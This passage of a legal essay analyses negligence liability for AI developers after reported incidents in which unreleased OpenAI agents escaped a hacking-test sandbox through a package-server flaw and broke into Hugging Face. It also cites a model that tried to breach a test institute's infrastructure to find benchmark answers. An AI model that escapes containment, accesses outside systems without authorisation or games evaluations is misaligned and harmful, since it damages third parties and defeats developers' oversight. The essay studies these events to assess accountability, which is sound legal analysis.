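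Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In its August report, OpenAI wrote that its own monitoring raised the first alert. This makes the allegation look weaker, but it doesn't help OpenAI very much, because even by that account the company took eleven days to notice.

Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to treat OpenAI alone as responsible for a problem that "every major AI lab" has found. Pusateri also pointed to the company's technical reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from instructions. The complaint about unequal treatment may be fair, but OpenAI can hardly call the problem unforeseeable if every major lab has found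 it.

### Florida and the other states

Florida filed its suit on June 1, before the break-in. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of marketing ChatGPT as safe despite known dangers. On September 28, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked the court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight.

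No other claimant has asked for such a drastic order this early. A temporary injunction normally protects the claimant until the court decides the case. Uthmeier may therefore have to explain how a claim about a chatbot already on sale justifies restraining research on models OpenAI has not released.

Other states have concentrated on evidence. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, directed OpenAI in early August to keep everything related to the break-in, including records of the other accounts and services that the agents used. The letter claims no money, but it could help a later claimant a good deal. A company that expects litigation has to preserve relevant evidence, and if it destroys logs after a warning like this, a court may let jurors assume that the logs would have hurt its case. (Iowa and seven other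 states sued OpenAI in October, mostly with claims that echo earlier ones against Meta, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain.)

### Who would be paid, and why Hugging Face has not sued

| Suit | What the claimant wants | Who would receive money |
|---|---|---|
| LASST v. OpenAI | An injunction against unauthorised access and unfair practices | Only LASST's lawyers, for their fees |
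| Four nonprofits v. five developers | An injunction | No victim |
| California v. OpenAI | Changed practices, civil penalties and the surrender of profits from risky practices | Mainly public funds |
| Florida v. OpenAI and Altman | Changed practices, civil penalties, damages and the surrender of profits | The state, and possibly Floridians harmed by ChatGPT |

California's penalties could vary widely depending on how a court counts violations. The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so OpenAI would owe at most $200,000 for 80 losses of control if each counted once. Penalties for misleading statements can be much larger. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson in a case that counted deceptive marketing communications individually. When the Attorney General wins such penalties, state law divides them between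 the county and the state.

Florida is asking for penalties as well as damages. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, and the state's own announcement says it seeks damages on behalf of Floridians. But the original claims concern ChatGPT, so this money would not cover the break-in at Hugging Face.

Hugging Face could sue for its own losses. According to Voss, it rebuilt compromised machines and hired outside forensics specialists. Section 502 lets a computer's owner recover what it reasonably spent to check whether an intruder altered or damaged the system, if the owner proves a knowing violation. Hugging Face has three years to bring that claim and two years to bring one under the federal act.

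Weil sees none of the usual practical obstacles to a lawsuit. OpenAI identified itself, publicly described its decision to weaken the relevant safeguards, and has plenty of money. Whitmer told WIRED that LASST went ahead because Hugging Face was taking no action, for what he called "structural reasons". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, has said he strongly believes that OpenAI had no malicious intent. A lack of malicious intent would matter under the hacking statutes, but it is not a defense to a negligence claim.

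Business considerations may matter more. Hugging Face hosts models for the AI industry, has accepted OpenAI's help with its defences, and would have to open its own security records to OpenAI's lawyers if it sued. It may reasonably think that recovering the cost of a few weeks' repairs does not justify a lawsuit. A smaller victim without such a relationship might decide differently, but its losses would probably also be mostly staff time and consultants' fees, which courts are often reluctant to compensate in negligence cases.

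## For which losses does a developer owe care to strangers?

Everyone in California owes strangers a duty of reasonable care not to injure them or damage their property, but that duty usually doesn't cover purely financial loss, so courts are reluctant to allow negligence claims for it. A company that finds an AI agent in its systems has typically spent a lot on its response and had little or nothing broken. Its claim may therefore depend on whether a judge will treat some of that spending as property damage.

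### Injury and property damage

The default duty of care under section 1714 applies in full to physical injury and property damage. A company owes this duty to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. As Van der Merwe and colleagues point out, the duty doesn't come from a contract, so it applies even if the developer never sold the victim anything.

Suppose an agent escapes a hacking test, reaches a hospital's network and stops a patient's infusion pump. The developer could argue that it had been careful, but it would almost certainly fail to persuade a judge that it owed the patient no duty of care. Frontier developers publish warnings about their own models' hacking abilities, so harm of this general kind is foreseeable. And a developer that already tells the public it tests in secure sandboxes would struggle to argue that a duty to do so would be a burden.

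### Purely financial loss

The default duty does not apply when the claimant has lost only money. This limit is called the economic loss rule, and the leading California case on it is *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). Between October 2015 and February 2016, a storage site outside Los Angeles leaked about 100,000 tons of natural gas, and some 15,000 people moved out of the area. Local businesses lost customers and sued the gas company for negligence, but none alleged injury or property damage. Justice Cuéllar wrote for a unanimous state supreme court that the company had owed them no duty to guard against "purely economic losses".

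The court accepted that the losses were foreseeable but had difficulty deciding where liability should stop. The businesses wanted to represent everyone trading within five miles of the leak, and the court could see no good reason to pay a shop 4.9 miles away and refuse one 5.1 miles away. Suppliers and laid-off employees would then have similar claims. There was also no obvious end date, since some customers might never return. Physical damage tends to be limited, whereas financial loss passes from one business to the next, and a company facing liability on that scale might give up a useful activity. Cuéllar added that a business can estimate and insure its own likely losses, but an insurer can hardly set a price for covering everybody whom an accident might make poorer.

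The court called this the "least-worst rule" and conceded that it lets someone with a slight injury sue while turning away someone in financial ruin. In a footnote relevant to hacked companies, the court expressed no view on whether the same line-drawing problems exist in cyberspace. It cited *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), in which Pennsylvania's supreme court let hospital employees sue their employer in negligence over stolen personal data, although their loss was purely financial. But that employer had collected the data, and an AI developer has usually collected nothing from the company its agent breaks into.

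The main exception is for a "special relationship". In *J'Aire Corp. v. Gregory* (Bird, 1979), decided by the same court, a county hired a contractor to renovate the premises of an airport restaurant. The contractor finished late, and the restaurant had to close for a month. The court held that the restaurant's operator could sue the contractor for lost profits even though they had no contract with each other. It weighed six factors: how far the transaction was meant to affect the claimant, how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it was that the claimant had suffered it, how closely the defendant's conduct was connected to it, how blameworthy that conduct was, and whether liability would help prevent future harm.

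Hugging Face could make a decent argument on five of these factors. The court thought the contractor's delay particularly blameworthy because it continued after warnings, and Hugging Face could point out that OpenAI had seen its agents misuse the package server before they broke out in July. Its difficulty is with the first factor, because the renovation was bound to affect the restaurant, while OpenAI's tests were not meant to affect Hugging Face at all. Parts of the 1979 opinion suggest broad liability for foreseeable financial harm, but the 2019 court read the exception as covering people whom a transaction was supposed to benefit, which probably rules out most strangers. The photographer whose accountant used an agent to tidy a shared folder is in a better position, though more clearly against the accountant than against the developer.

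### What counts as harm to a computer?

A hacked company will usually do better to argue that the agent damaged its property. The main California authority on harm to computers is the state Supreme Court's decision in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Kourosh Hamidi, a former Intel engineer, sent six mass emails criticising the company to thousands of its employees, and continued after Intel told him to stop. Intel sued him for trespass to chattels (roughly, interfering with someone else's movable property) and lost, by four votes to three according to Internet Library. The court ruled against Intel because Hamidi had not damaged its computers, impaired their working or deprived Intel of their use for any substantial time. The time employees spent reading the emails did not count. Nor did the time technical staff spent trying to block them, because the court thought it circular to prove an injury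 by pointing to efforts to avoid one.

Intel v. Hamidi doesn't settle what counts as property damage in negligence, because it concerned trespass to chattels, which requires intentional interference. It also differs from a case in which an agent seizes administrator control, because Hamidi broke no security barrier and used the email system for its ordinary purpose. Still, a California judge would probably start from this decision when deciding which of an intrusion victim's costs are property damage.

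**Corrupted or deleted data** is the strongest item. The court in *Intel v. Hamidi* looked for damage to "hardware or software", which suggests that altering software is enough. Insurance cases are split. In *Ward General v. Employers Fire* (2003), a California appeals court held that losing a database was not a "direct physical loss", because information has no physical substance. Ohio's supreme court took a similar view of a software company's files in the ransomware case described in Carlton Fields' *Ohio Supreme Court Finds Insured's Ransomware Payment Not Covered Under Business Owners*. But a federal judge in Arizona held in *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000) that "physical damage" to computers includes loss of use and function. These judges were all interpreting the wording of a policy, so a court hearing a negligence case could decide differently. The photographer would probably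 win this point, because the server stopped working as an archive after the agent arrived.

Winning it matters for other losses too. According to Bird, someone whose property a careless defendant has damaged can also recover the profits lost while repairing or replacing it. The photographer could therefore claim for album orders that were lost while a specialist tried to restore the files. But the loss has to result from the damage. Hugging Face might be able to claim the cost of restoring the repository that agents altered and rebuilding machines, but it could not charge OpenAI for every hour its staff spent on the incident.

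**Downtime** can also count as harm to property, if it lasts long enough for someone to estimate the loss. *Intel v. Hamidi* approved an earlier case in which an automated program, searching for a telephone company's access codes, overloaded the system so that some subscribers couldn't get a line. More recently, Internet Cases' *X can claim trespass to chattel in data scraping case* reports that a court let the social network X pursue a trespass claim over automated copying that allegedly overwhelmed its servers and forced it to buy more capacity. An agent that crashes a company's servers, or ties them up with its own work, would cause similar harm. The claim is weaker if the company switched off healthy servers as a precaution, because the developer can argue that this downtime was a cost of avoiding harm.

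Delta's suit against CrowdStrike, the largest recent downtime case, is of limited help to strangers. In July 2024, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a security firm, crashed more than eight million computers, and Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights. The Star's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a Georgia judge let the airline pursue gross negligence and computer trespass claims. But the two companies had a contract, and according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*, the judge refused to exempt them from the economic loss rule because two sophisticated businesses could have agreed to exclude it. By CrowdStrike's account in FOX 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*, the gross negligence claim survived because Delta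 alleged a "confidential relationship". A company attacked by an escaped agent has no such relationship with the developer, although it also hasn't signed a contract capping its damages.

**Staff time, forensic costs and replaced credentials** are usually the largest part of the company's costs and the hardest to recover. A stolen password still works, and the company replaces it to prevent another break-in, which is the kind of cost that Intel failed to recover. For salaried staff, the developer will also argue that the company would have paid them anyway.

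The victim can reply by citing the Restatement, which allows someone whose legally protected interests a wrongdoer has endangered to recover the reasonable cost of averting the threatened harm. Hamidi threatened nothing worse than another email, whereas an agent with administrator control can delete anything. This distinction seems fair, but I don't expect every judge to accept it.

The victim can also improve its chances of recovery by separately recording what it spends to find and undo actual alterations, because those costs resemble an ordinary repair bill.

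**Copied data** is unlikely to count as damaged property. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judicial Council of California Issues Opinion in Hector Casillas Vs. Berkshire Hathaway* (2022) reproduces much of an appeals court's opinion in a case about copied files. Two people alleged that insurers had arranged for investigators to hack a document system almost daily for 15 months and copy about 33,000 litigation files. They conceded that the hacking had not corrupted the files or stopped anyone from using them, and the court threw out their trespass claim. If deliberate copying on that scale did not injure property, an agent's copying of four code repositories probably would not either. The claimants had abandoned a separate privacy claim, so the court did not decide whether privacy law would have given them a remedy.

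People whose personal information an agent copies may find it easier to sue the company that stored it than the agent's developer. Orrick's *11th Circuit revises data breach negligence claim* (2023) reports that a federal appeals court revived a negligence claim against an airport retailer, which could have foreseen a ransomware attack on its employees' data. Even then, the claimant may need to show that someone misused the data. *Georgia Federal Court Holds That To Establish Article III Standing To Sue* (Maatman, Bjork and Garippo, 2026) reports that a judge dismissed a case against the cryptocurrency company Bitcoin Depot in April because the claimant had alleged no specific misuse. A Hugging Face user could thus have a better claim against Hugging Face than against OpenAI, which seems the wrong way round.

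**Lost customers** are a purely financial loss unless they left because of damaged property or downtime. A business probably can't recover for customers who left because the break-in was embarrassing. Businesses further down the supply chain are even less likely to recover. After a ransomware attack in 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut its 5,500-mile fuel pipeline, and a gas station sued it on behalf of more than 11,000 others. Manins (2022) reports in *Ga. Judge Axes Gas Station's Class Suit Over Pipeline Hack* that a federal judge found Colonial owed the station no duty. The gas stations were suing the hackers' victim, but a developer whose agent had caused the shutdown would make the same argument about indirect losses.

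### The remedial black hole

Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), calls such gaps the "remedial black-hole problem". Suppose a business tells an AI sales agent to keep its online shop profitable, and the agent defrauds a customer. The developer carelessly failed to test whether the agent would do this. The customer has lost only money and has no special relationship with the developer, so she can't recover her loss from the developer under ordinary negligence law. A fraud claim against the developer would also fail, because nobody there meant to deceive her. She could ask the shop for a refund, but the shop may have no money.

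Ramakrishnan compares the developer to a famous stock trader who carelessly lets a parrot escape. The parrot makes plausible remarks about the market, and someone loses money by acting on them. Under the economic loss rule, the trader owes that person nothing. The same rule applies to the developer of a fraudulent AI agent, though most people would think such an agent very different from a talkative parrot. In another example, which is close to what happened to Hugging Face, a model repeatedly enters a company's database and damages nothing, but the company has to spend heavily to understand the threat and protect itself. Citing *Intel v. Hamidi*, Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law currently offers that company no redress.

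The proposed remedy is a new duty on developers to take care not to create and release agents that do what would be a crime or an intentional tort if a comparable person did it. Claimants would still have to prove carelessness, but not that anyone at the developer knew of the act. They could also recover purely financial loss. Outside testing firms might owe a narrower duty, perhaps only to avoid gross negligence, and non-profit testers might owe none. These limits would matter to a firm like Irregular, whose test environment was online by mistake.

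One argument for the duty is that developers have promised governments to guard against such behaviour, and might have faced more regulation if they hadn't. This argument is a little weak, since Hugging Face did not rely on those promises. Another argument is that courts have created new torts before, such as invasion of privacy, when the law fell behind ordinary ideas of responsibility. Public opinion gives this some support. In a poll reported in The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies*, 79% of respondents said that AI companies should definitely or probably be liable for harmful advice from their chatbots, although giving advice is very different from hacking.

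The best argument for a duty of care is that the developer made the agent, including its tendency to misbehave. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court let victims of a banker's fraud sue the bank for negligent supervision, even though they lost only money. The bank allegedly had reason to know from the banker's past behaviour that he might commit fraud. A developer arguably has a closer connection to its agent than a bank has to someone it hired.

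The duty would mostly avoid the unlimited liability that worried the court in the gas leak case, because it would cover people whom the agent had actually defrauded or hacked, and it will often be possible to identify them from logs. A popular agent could still cheat a million customers, and the developer's liability would then be enormous. But each customer would have a definite loss, and the number of victims doesn't relieve a factory of liability for poisoning a million people.

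The difficult cases are those where one break-in hurts many other businesses. If the agents had taken Hugging Face offline, every company that downloads models from it might have lost working time. Ramakrishnan suggests borrowing from the federal hacking statute, but that statute lets any person who suffers damage or loss sue. California's section 502 would be safer to borrow from, because only owners and lessees can sue under it. The insurance argument also still applies, since a hosting company can probably insure its own systems more easily than a developer can insure against whatever its agents might do anywhere. California's supreme court declined to extend tort law in both the Intel and gas leak cases, and suggested in the gas leak case that the legislature was better placed to act.

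The wording of the proposed duty does not fit a model that the developer never released, like the one that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. Ramakrishnan clearly wants negligence law to cover models that escape from internal tests, and most of the reasoning applies to them, because the developer made the agent and had more control over it than over one that customers were using. But a duty not to create agents that hack would be a poor fit for safety testing, where the purpose may be to find out how well a model can hack. For unreleased models, it would make more sense to require reasonable care to stop the agent from hacking outside the test.

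If the court accepted that deleting the archive damaged property, the photographer could rely on the ordinary duty of care and would not need a new one, whether or not the developer had released the model.

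## What does reasonable care require in testing a dangerous model?

Once a judge accepts that a developer owed the victim a duty of care, a jury decides how much care was enough. No statute lists the precautions for testing a model that can hack, so the lawyers on each side have to argue what those precautions should have been.

### Weighing a precaution against the risk

The best-known way to judge a precaution comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944, the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier, drifted into a tanker's propeller and sank. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, because the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. The question for Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947) was whether the barge's owner had been careless to leave it unattended. He wrote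 that this depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Failing to take a precaution is careless when

B < P × L

A developer running a risky test should take any precaution whose burden is smaller than the harm it can be expected to prevent. Hand thought the barge owner had fallen short of this standard, because the harbour was crowded and the attendant had no good excuse for being away, and the owner had to absorb a third of the loss from the sinking. But Hand wrote that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison" and limited the ruling to daytime working hours.

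Suppose a developer discovers that its agents have been misusing the server that supplies their software. A one-week pause to fix the server would cost $2 million and eliminate the risk of a break-in during that week. A break-in would cost other people $60 million.

| Chance of a break-in | Expected loss to others (P × L) | Cost of the pause (B) | Is it careless to carry on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.6 million | $2 million | No |
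| 5% | $3 million | $2 million | Yes |

The answer changes when the probability of the loss, P, is about 3.3%, which is the $2 million cost of the pause divided by the $60 million loss. Even if both sides agreed on those two amounts, the case would still depend on what the developer should have believed about P.

If the chance was 1% and the break-in happened anyway, the victims would bear the whole $60 million. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk agents pose to third parties.

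Assuming that the pause removes all the risk favors the claimant. If the pause only cut the chance of a break-in from 5% to 2.5%, it would prevent an expected $1.5 million of loss, which is less than its $2 million cost. A claimant will therefore usually do better to point to a cheaper precaution. Paying an engineer $20,000 to watch the agents for the week would be worthwhile if the chance of a break-in were above about 0.07%, even if the engineer caught only half of the break-ins.

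The developer can also dispute the other numbers. Much of the $60 million might be staff time and lost business. The developer usually owes strangers no duty of care for such losses, so it could argue that they don't belong in L. It could also add the public benefit of safety testing to B. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it takes more account than strict liability of the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders. But the public benefit of testing seems a weak argument against a one-week pause, since the developer could delay the model's release by a week as well, so nobody would be using an untested model in the meantime.

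California courts don't give jurors Hand's formula, and he offered the algebra only as an illustration. A jury shown such figures might think the developer had gambled with other people's money. But the reasoning is hard to avoid, because if the developer argues that a precaution was too expensive, the plaintiff can reply that an accident would have cost more.

### What should the developer have believed?

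P is the probability of harm that a reasonable developer would have estimated before the accident, using what it knew and what it should have found out. Hand noted that the danger from a moored barge rises when a storm threatens. Similarly, a developer should raise its estimate when its agents start probing the sandbox.

Some warnings came before July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test in April in which a researcher challenged an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message. It did so, and then built a multistep route to the wider internet. Because the researcher had asked for the escape, the test is better evidence of what models could do than of what they would do without being asked. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that the job there included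 considering what happens when models can "reward-hack their way through the infrastructure". That would help a claimant show that people at OpenAI had thought about this kind of accident well before it happened.

OpenAI also disclosed, a day before it admitted the Hugging Face break-in, that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. How much that incident helps a claimant depends on when it happened and who knew about it. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro 2026) cites a report from late July that a model had tried to breach the UK AI Security Institute's own test infrastructure to find answers to an impossible benchmark. That report came too late to serve as a warning before the Hugging Face break-in, but anyone who ran a similar test in August should have taken it into account.

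Anthropic's first search of its records gives developers a rough estimate of the risk. It found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, 500 runs would carry about a 1% chance of an incident and 2,500 runs about a 5% chance, so a risk that looks negligible for each run can become significant over a week of testing. But the rate is an average over many set-ups, and a developer whose agents have already found a way out should assume a much higher one.

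A developer that investigates its model's risks creates evidence that it knew about them. Ramakrishnan worries that liability will therefore discourage companies from looking for dangers and disclosing them. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that thorough safety records reduce a responsible developer's exposure to liability. Both could be right, because the effect of a record depends on what the developer does next. A memo that puts the chance of a break-in at 5% is strong evidence for a developer that then paused the test, and against one that carried on. A developer that stays ignorant can still be liable, because the jury can ask what it *should* have known, but a claimant will find this harder to prove without the memo.

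### Following the industry's custom

Testing a model in the same way as other developers helps a developer's defence, but it isn't conclusive. The leading case is again one of Hand's, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges when a gale sank a barge from each tow. The day before the gale, a radio forecast had helped persuade four other tows to take shelter. The two tugs missed a more worrying forecast that evening because their captains' private radios were broken and the owner had not supplied any. The court held the tugs liable, although only one shipping line had equipped its tugs with radios. Hand wrote that reasonable care is usually what people commonly do, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

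Kierans and colleagues, one of whom works at Hugging Face, cite the case to show that common practice cannot override reasonable practice. They describe sailing without a radio as common practice, which goes a little further than Hand did. He thought there was "no custom at all as to receiving sets" because some tugs had them and some did not. He added that when some operators think a device necessary, a court can say they were right and the others too slack. This reasoning may be more useful against an AI developer, because a claimant needs to find only one competitor that took the precaution.

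The major frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which California's legislature has called "an industry best practice", and they commonly run dangerous tests in sandboxes. But they don't seem to agree on how isolated a sandbox should be, or on whether somebody has to watch the agents in real time. Outsiders also know little about what most of them do. As of July, according to KQED, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures.

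Industry practice can also become less careful. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. Under Hand's rule, the four companies can't lower the legal standard by all becoming less careful. Their old promises might even help a claimant show that they once considered pausing practical, although pausing development is a much bigger step than pausing one test.

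If an agent enters someone's systems in 2027, the claimant could cite Anthropic's decision to take its internal evaluations offline, as Judge Hand cited the one tugboat line with radios. That decision would be less useful in a claim against a developer over something that happened in July 2026. California's evidence rules also stop a claimant from using a defendant's own later repairs to prove the defendant was careless.

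### Written standards a claimant could cite

Under the doctrine of negligence per se, breaking a written rule can make carelessness much easier to prove. If a driver without headlights hits someone at night, the jury hardly needs to debate whether a careful driver would have switched them on. California presumes that a defendant who broke a statute or regulation was negligent if the violation caused injury to a person or property, the accident was of the kind lawmakers wanted to prevent, and the victim was someone they wanted to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it acted as a sensible person trying to obey the law would have.

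| Standard | In force in July 2026? | Does it cover internal testing? | Can breaking it establish negligence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own safety framework | Yes | Yes, if the developer wrote it that way | Not by itself, but a jury can consider it |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Probably, but only for catastrophic risks | Possibly, but most victims would struggle to meet the conditions |
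| New York's RAISE Act | No, from January 1, 2027 | Probably, with the same limit and a link to New York | Possibly, with the same difficulty |
| Standards under the White House accord | No, due by January 31, 2027 | Not yet clear | Not by themselves while they remain voluntary |

SB 53 requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and comply with it. According to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53* (2025), the framework must address catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The law doesn't define internal use, but running an unreleased model in the company's own hacking test seems an obvious example. A company that ignores its framework during such a test may therefore be breaking the law.

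The difficulty is the word "catastrophic", which the law defines as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A claimant could point out that the law mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, which describes what happened to Hugging Face well. The developer would reply that the legislature was concerned with disasters, and that copying four code repositories is not one. The developer probably has the better argument, because the threshold is part of the definition. A jury might still hear about the violation as ordinary evidence of carelessness.

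The penalty for breaking SB 53 is at most $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can seek it. But the law preserves all other remedies, so it doesn't displace a negligence claim. The legislature also found that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks, which is close to Hand's reasoning. An earlier California bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, would have gone further by imposing an explicit duty of "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024), written before the veto, quotes this duty.

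According to KQED, SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident because nobody was killed or hurt and the harm was not catastrophic. KQED also says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law's exception is narrower. Developers must report four kinds of incident to the state within 15 days of discovering them, and only one kind has an exception for evaluations. In that kind, a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception applies if the developer designed the evaluation to elicit "this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the state could argue that OpenAI had to report any such deception, although it would still need to show the increased catastrophic risk.

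A report might not have helped a victim much, because it would have gone to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts such reports from public records requests. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thinks the law is strong but does not consider the work done. The duty to follow a framework is probably more useful to a negligence plaintiff than the duty to report.

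The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of this, including the provision on internal use and the definition of catastrophic risk, but it requires reports within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It applies only to models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it might not cover a research model that a Californian company kept only on its own servers outside New York. The act creates no private right to sue. It preserves existing remedies, but a judge might see negligence per se as a way around that restriction.

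The White House accord, which President Trump and six AI companies signed in September 2026, is harder to assess because the standards don't exist yet. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (Sputnik International, 2026) reports that the White House has since said the companies will establish minimum standards for AI oversight by January 31, 2027. Those standards will probably cover internal testing, but it isn't yet clear whether they will include anything specific about sandboxes.

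If they do, breaking them would be useful evidence of carelessness. Complying would help the developer, but a jury could still find the standards too lax, especially if the companies largely wrote them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the accord binding. A binding federal rule on test environments could support negligence per se much more easily than SB 53 could, if it were meant to protect outsiders from ordinary break-ins as well as disasters.

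**A developer's own framework** can be the most specific of these documents, and the claimant doesn't have to prove a catastrophic risk to use it as evidence. But companies sometimes promise more than the law requires, and courts generally don't treat every broken promise as negligence, partly because that would punish the more ambitious companies. SB 53 creates a similar problem because it penalises a developer for breaching its own framework, and a vague framework is difficult to breach. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

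### Should AI developers answer to a professional standard?

Choi, a law professor at the University of Colorado, argues that courts should focus more on judging the people who build AI and less on the system's technical features. He thinks products liability, and comparisons of AI to children or wild animals, let engineers distance themselves from the harm they cause. In a negligence case, the jury would consider how carefully people designed, tested and maintained the model. A specialist would have to know the techniques that competent specialists commonly use, but would not have to adopt the latest research before it was well established.

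This suits the Hugging Face case fairly well, because the useful questions there are about people, namely who decided that the package server was safe and who was supposed to be watching it. Choi recognises, however, that a standard of reasonable care works less well when experts disagree about what is reasonable. Software engineers have argued about good practice for decades without settling it. In its AI risk framework, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, leaves important thresholds to "human judgment" and admits a lack of consensus on how to measure risk.

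Choi therefore suggests that the standard for doctors and lawyers might fit AI developers better. These professionals are liable only if they depart from an established custom of their profession, and following a respectable minority approach is a defence. AI experts would have to testify about their industry's customs, which would make those customs more public. He also sees some reason to expect agreement eventually, since the field is small and most developers use similar methods.

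For now, a professional standard would probably make things worse for victims. If there is no settled custom on how to isolate a hacking agent, a claimant can't show that the developer departed from one. Under ordinary negligence, the jury can instead ask whether the precaution was worth its cost. A professional standard would also give up much of the protection of *The T.J. Hooper*, because a handful of competing companies would set the test for their own conduct. Many thousands of medical practitioners outside any one hospital can testify that a colleague was careless, but few people outside the frontier developers know how those companies run their tests.

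The proposal could appeal to claimants because, as Choi notes, the economic loss rule does not apply to professional malpractice. But malpractice claims usually come from clients, and Hugging Face was not OpenAI's client in any relevant sense. AI professionals would also need malpractice insurance, which did not exist for them when Choi wrote and which insurers would have to price by trial and error. Many commentators think a profession also needs licences, though Choi is not convinced.

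Choi's most practical suggestion may be to list plainly unacceptable practices, as the Federal Trade Commission and others have begun to do for cybersecurity. Experts could agree on some of the worst mistakes even if they disagree about the best sandbox. A good first entry would be telling a hacking agent that it is offline without checking the connection.

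## How can carelessness be proved when the test was built to be isolated?

A developer whose model escapes from a test can cite the sandbox as evidence of care. OpenAI has not yet had to defend a damages claim over the Hugging Face break-in, but it has published many of the facts it would rely on, and some of them help its case a good deal.

### OpenAI's best defence

OpenAI knew that the models it was testing could hack, so it ran them in sandboxes with no direct connection to the internet. The internal server that supplied their software packages ran Artifactory, a JFrog product. In July the agents got out through a zero-day in Artifactory, a flaw unknown to anyone who could have fixed it, so JFrog had not yet written a patch for OpenAI to install. Cameron, in *The five-day gap*, is wary of the term "zero-day" because it makes the models sound so impressive, but he accepts that it fits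 the flaw in the package server. He is less sure that it fits the weaknesses the agents used at Hugging Face.

When OpenAI's staff discovered on July 5 that agents had taken over the server, they shut it down the same day, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to JFrog. According to OpenAI, the agents that got out on July 8 used a different flaw. If so, the July 8 escape doesn't obviously show that OpenAI was careless in responding to the earlier incident.

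Finally, OpenAI can object that jurors may judge it with hindsight. They should judge the company by what it knew or ought to have known at the time, which is hard to do once they know the outcome. In an experiment published by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski in 1995, about three quarters of the people who considered a city's flood defences before any flood thought further precautions weren't worth taking. A majority of those who considered parallel evidence after a flood thought the city had been negligent not to take them. A procedure meant to correct for hindsight made no significant difference. Monroy warns companies in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may similarly treat a model's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

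If the claimant's only complaint were that OpenAI had failed to find the flaw in Artifactory, this defence would probably succeed.

### Isolation as evidence of foreseeability

The sandbox also helps the claimant, because isolating a program suggests that the developer thought it could do harm. OpenAI's report lists the risks that its network controls were meant to address, starting with "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity". OpenAI would therefore struggle to convince a jury that it never expected an agent to try to reach the internet. It could still argue that it didn't expect hundreds of agents to cooperate, and it describes the break-in as the first known case of its kind. But to prove foreseeability, the claimant only has to show that the general kind of accident was foreseeable, not exactly how it happened.

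The claimant can use the sandbox to show that OpenAI knew about the danger, but must still show that something was wrong with the sandbox or with the way people ran it. If building a sandbox were enough to prove carelessness, a developer that hadn't built one would be better off in court, which would be absurd.

### Did the barrier suit the test?

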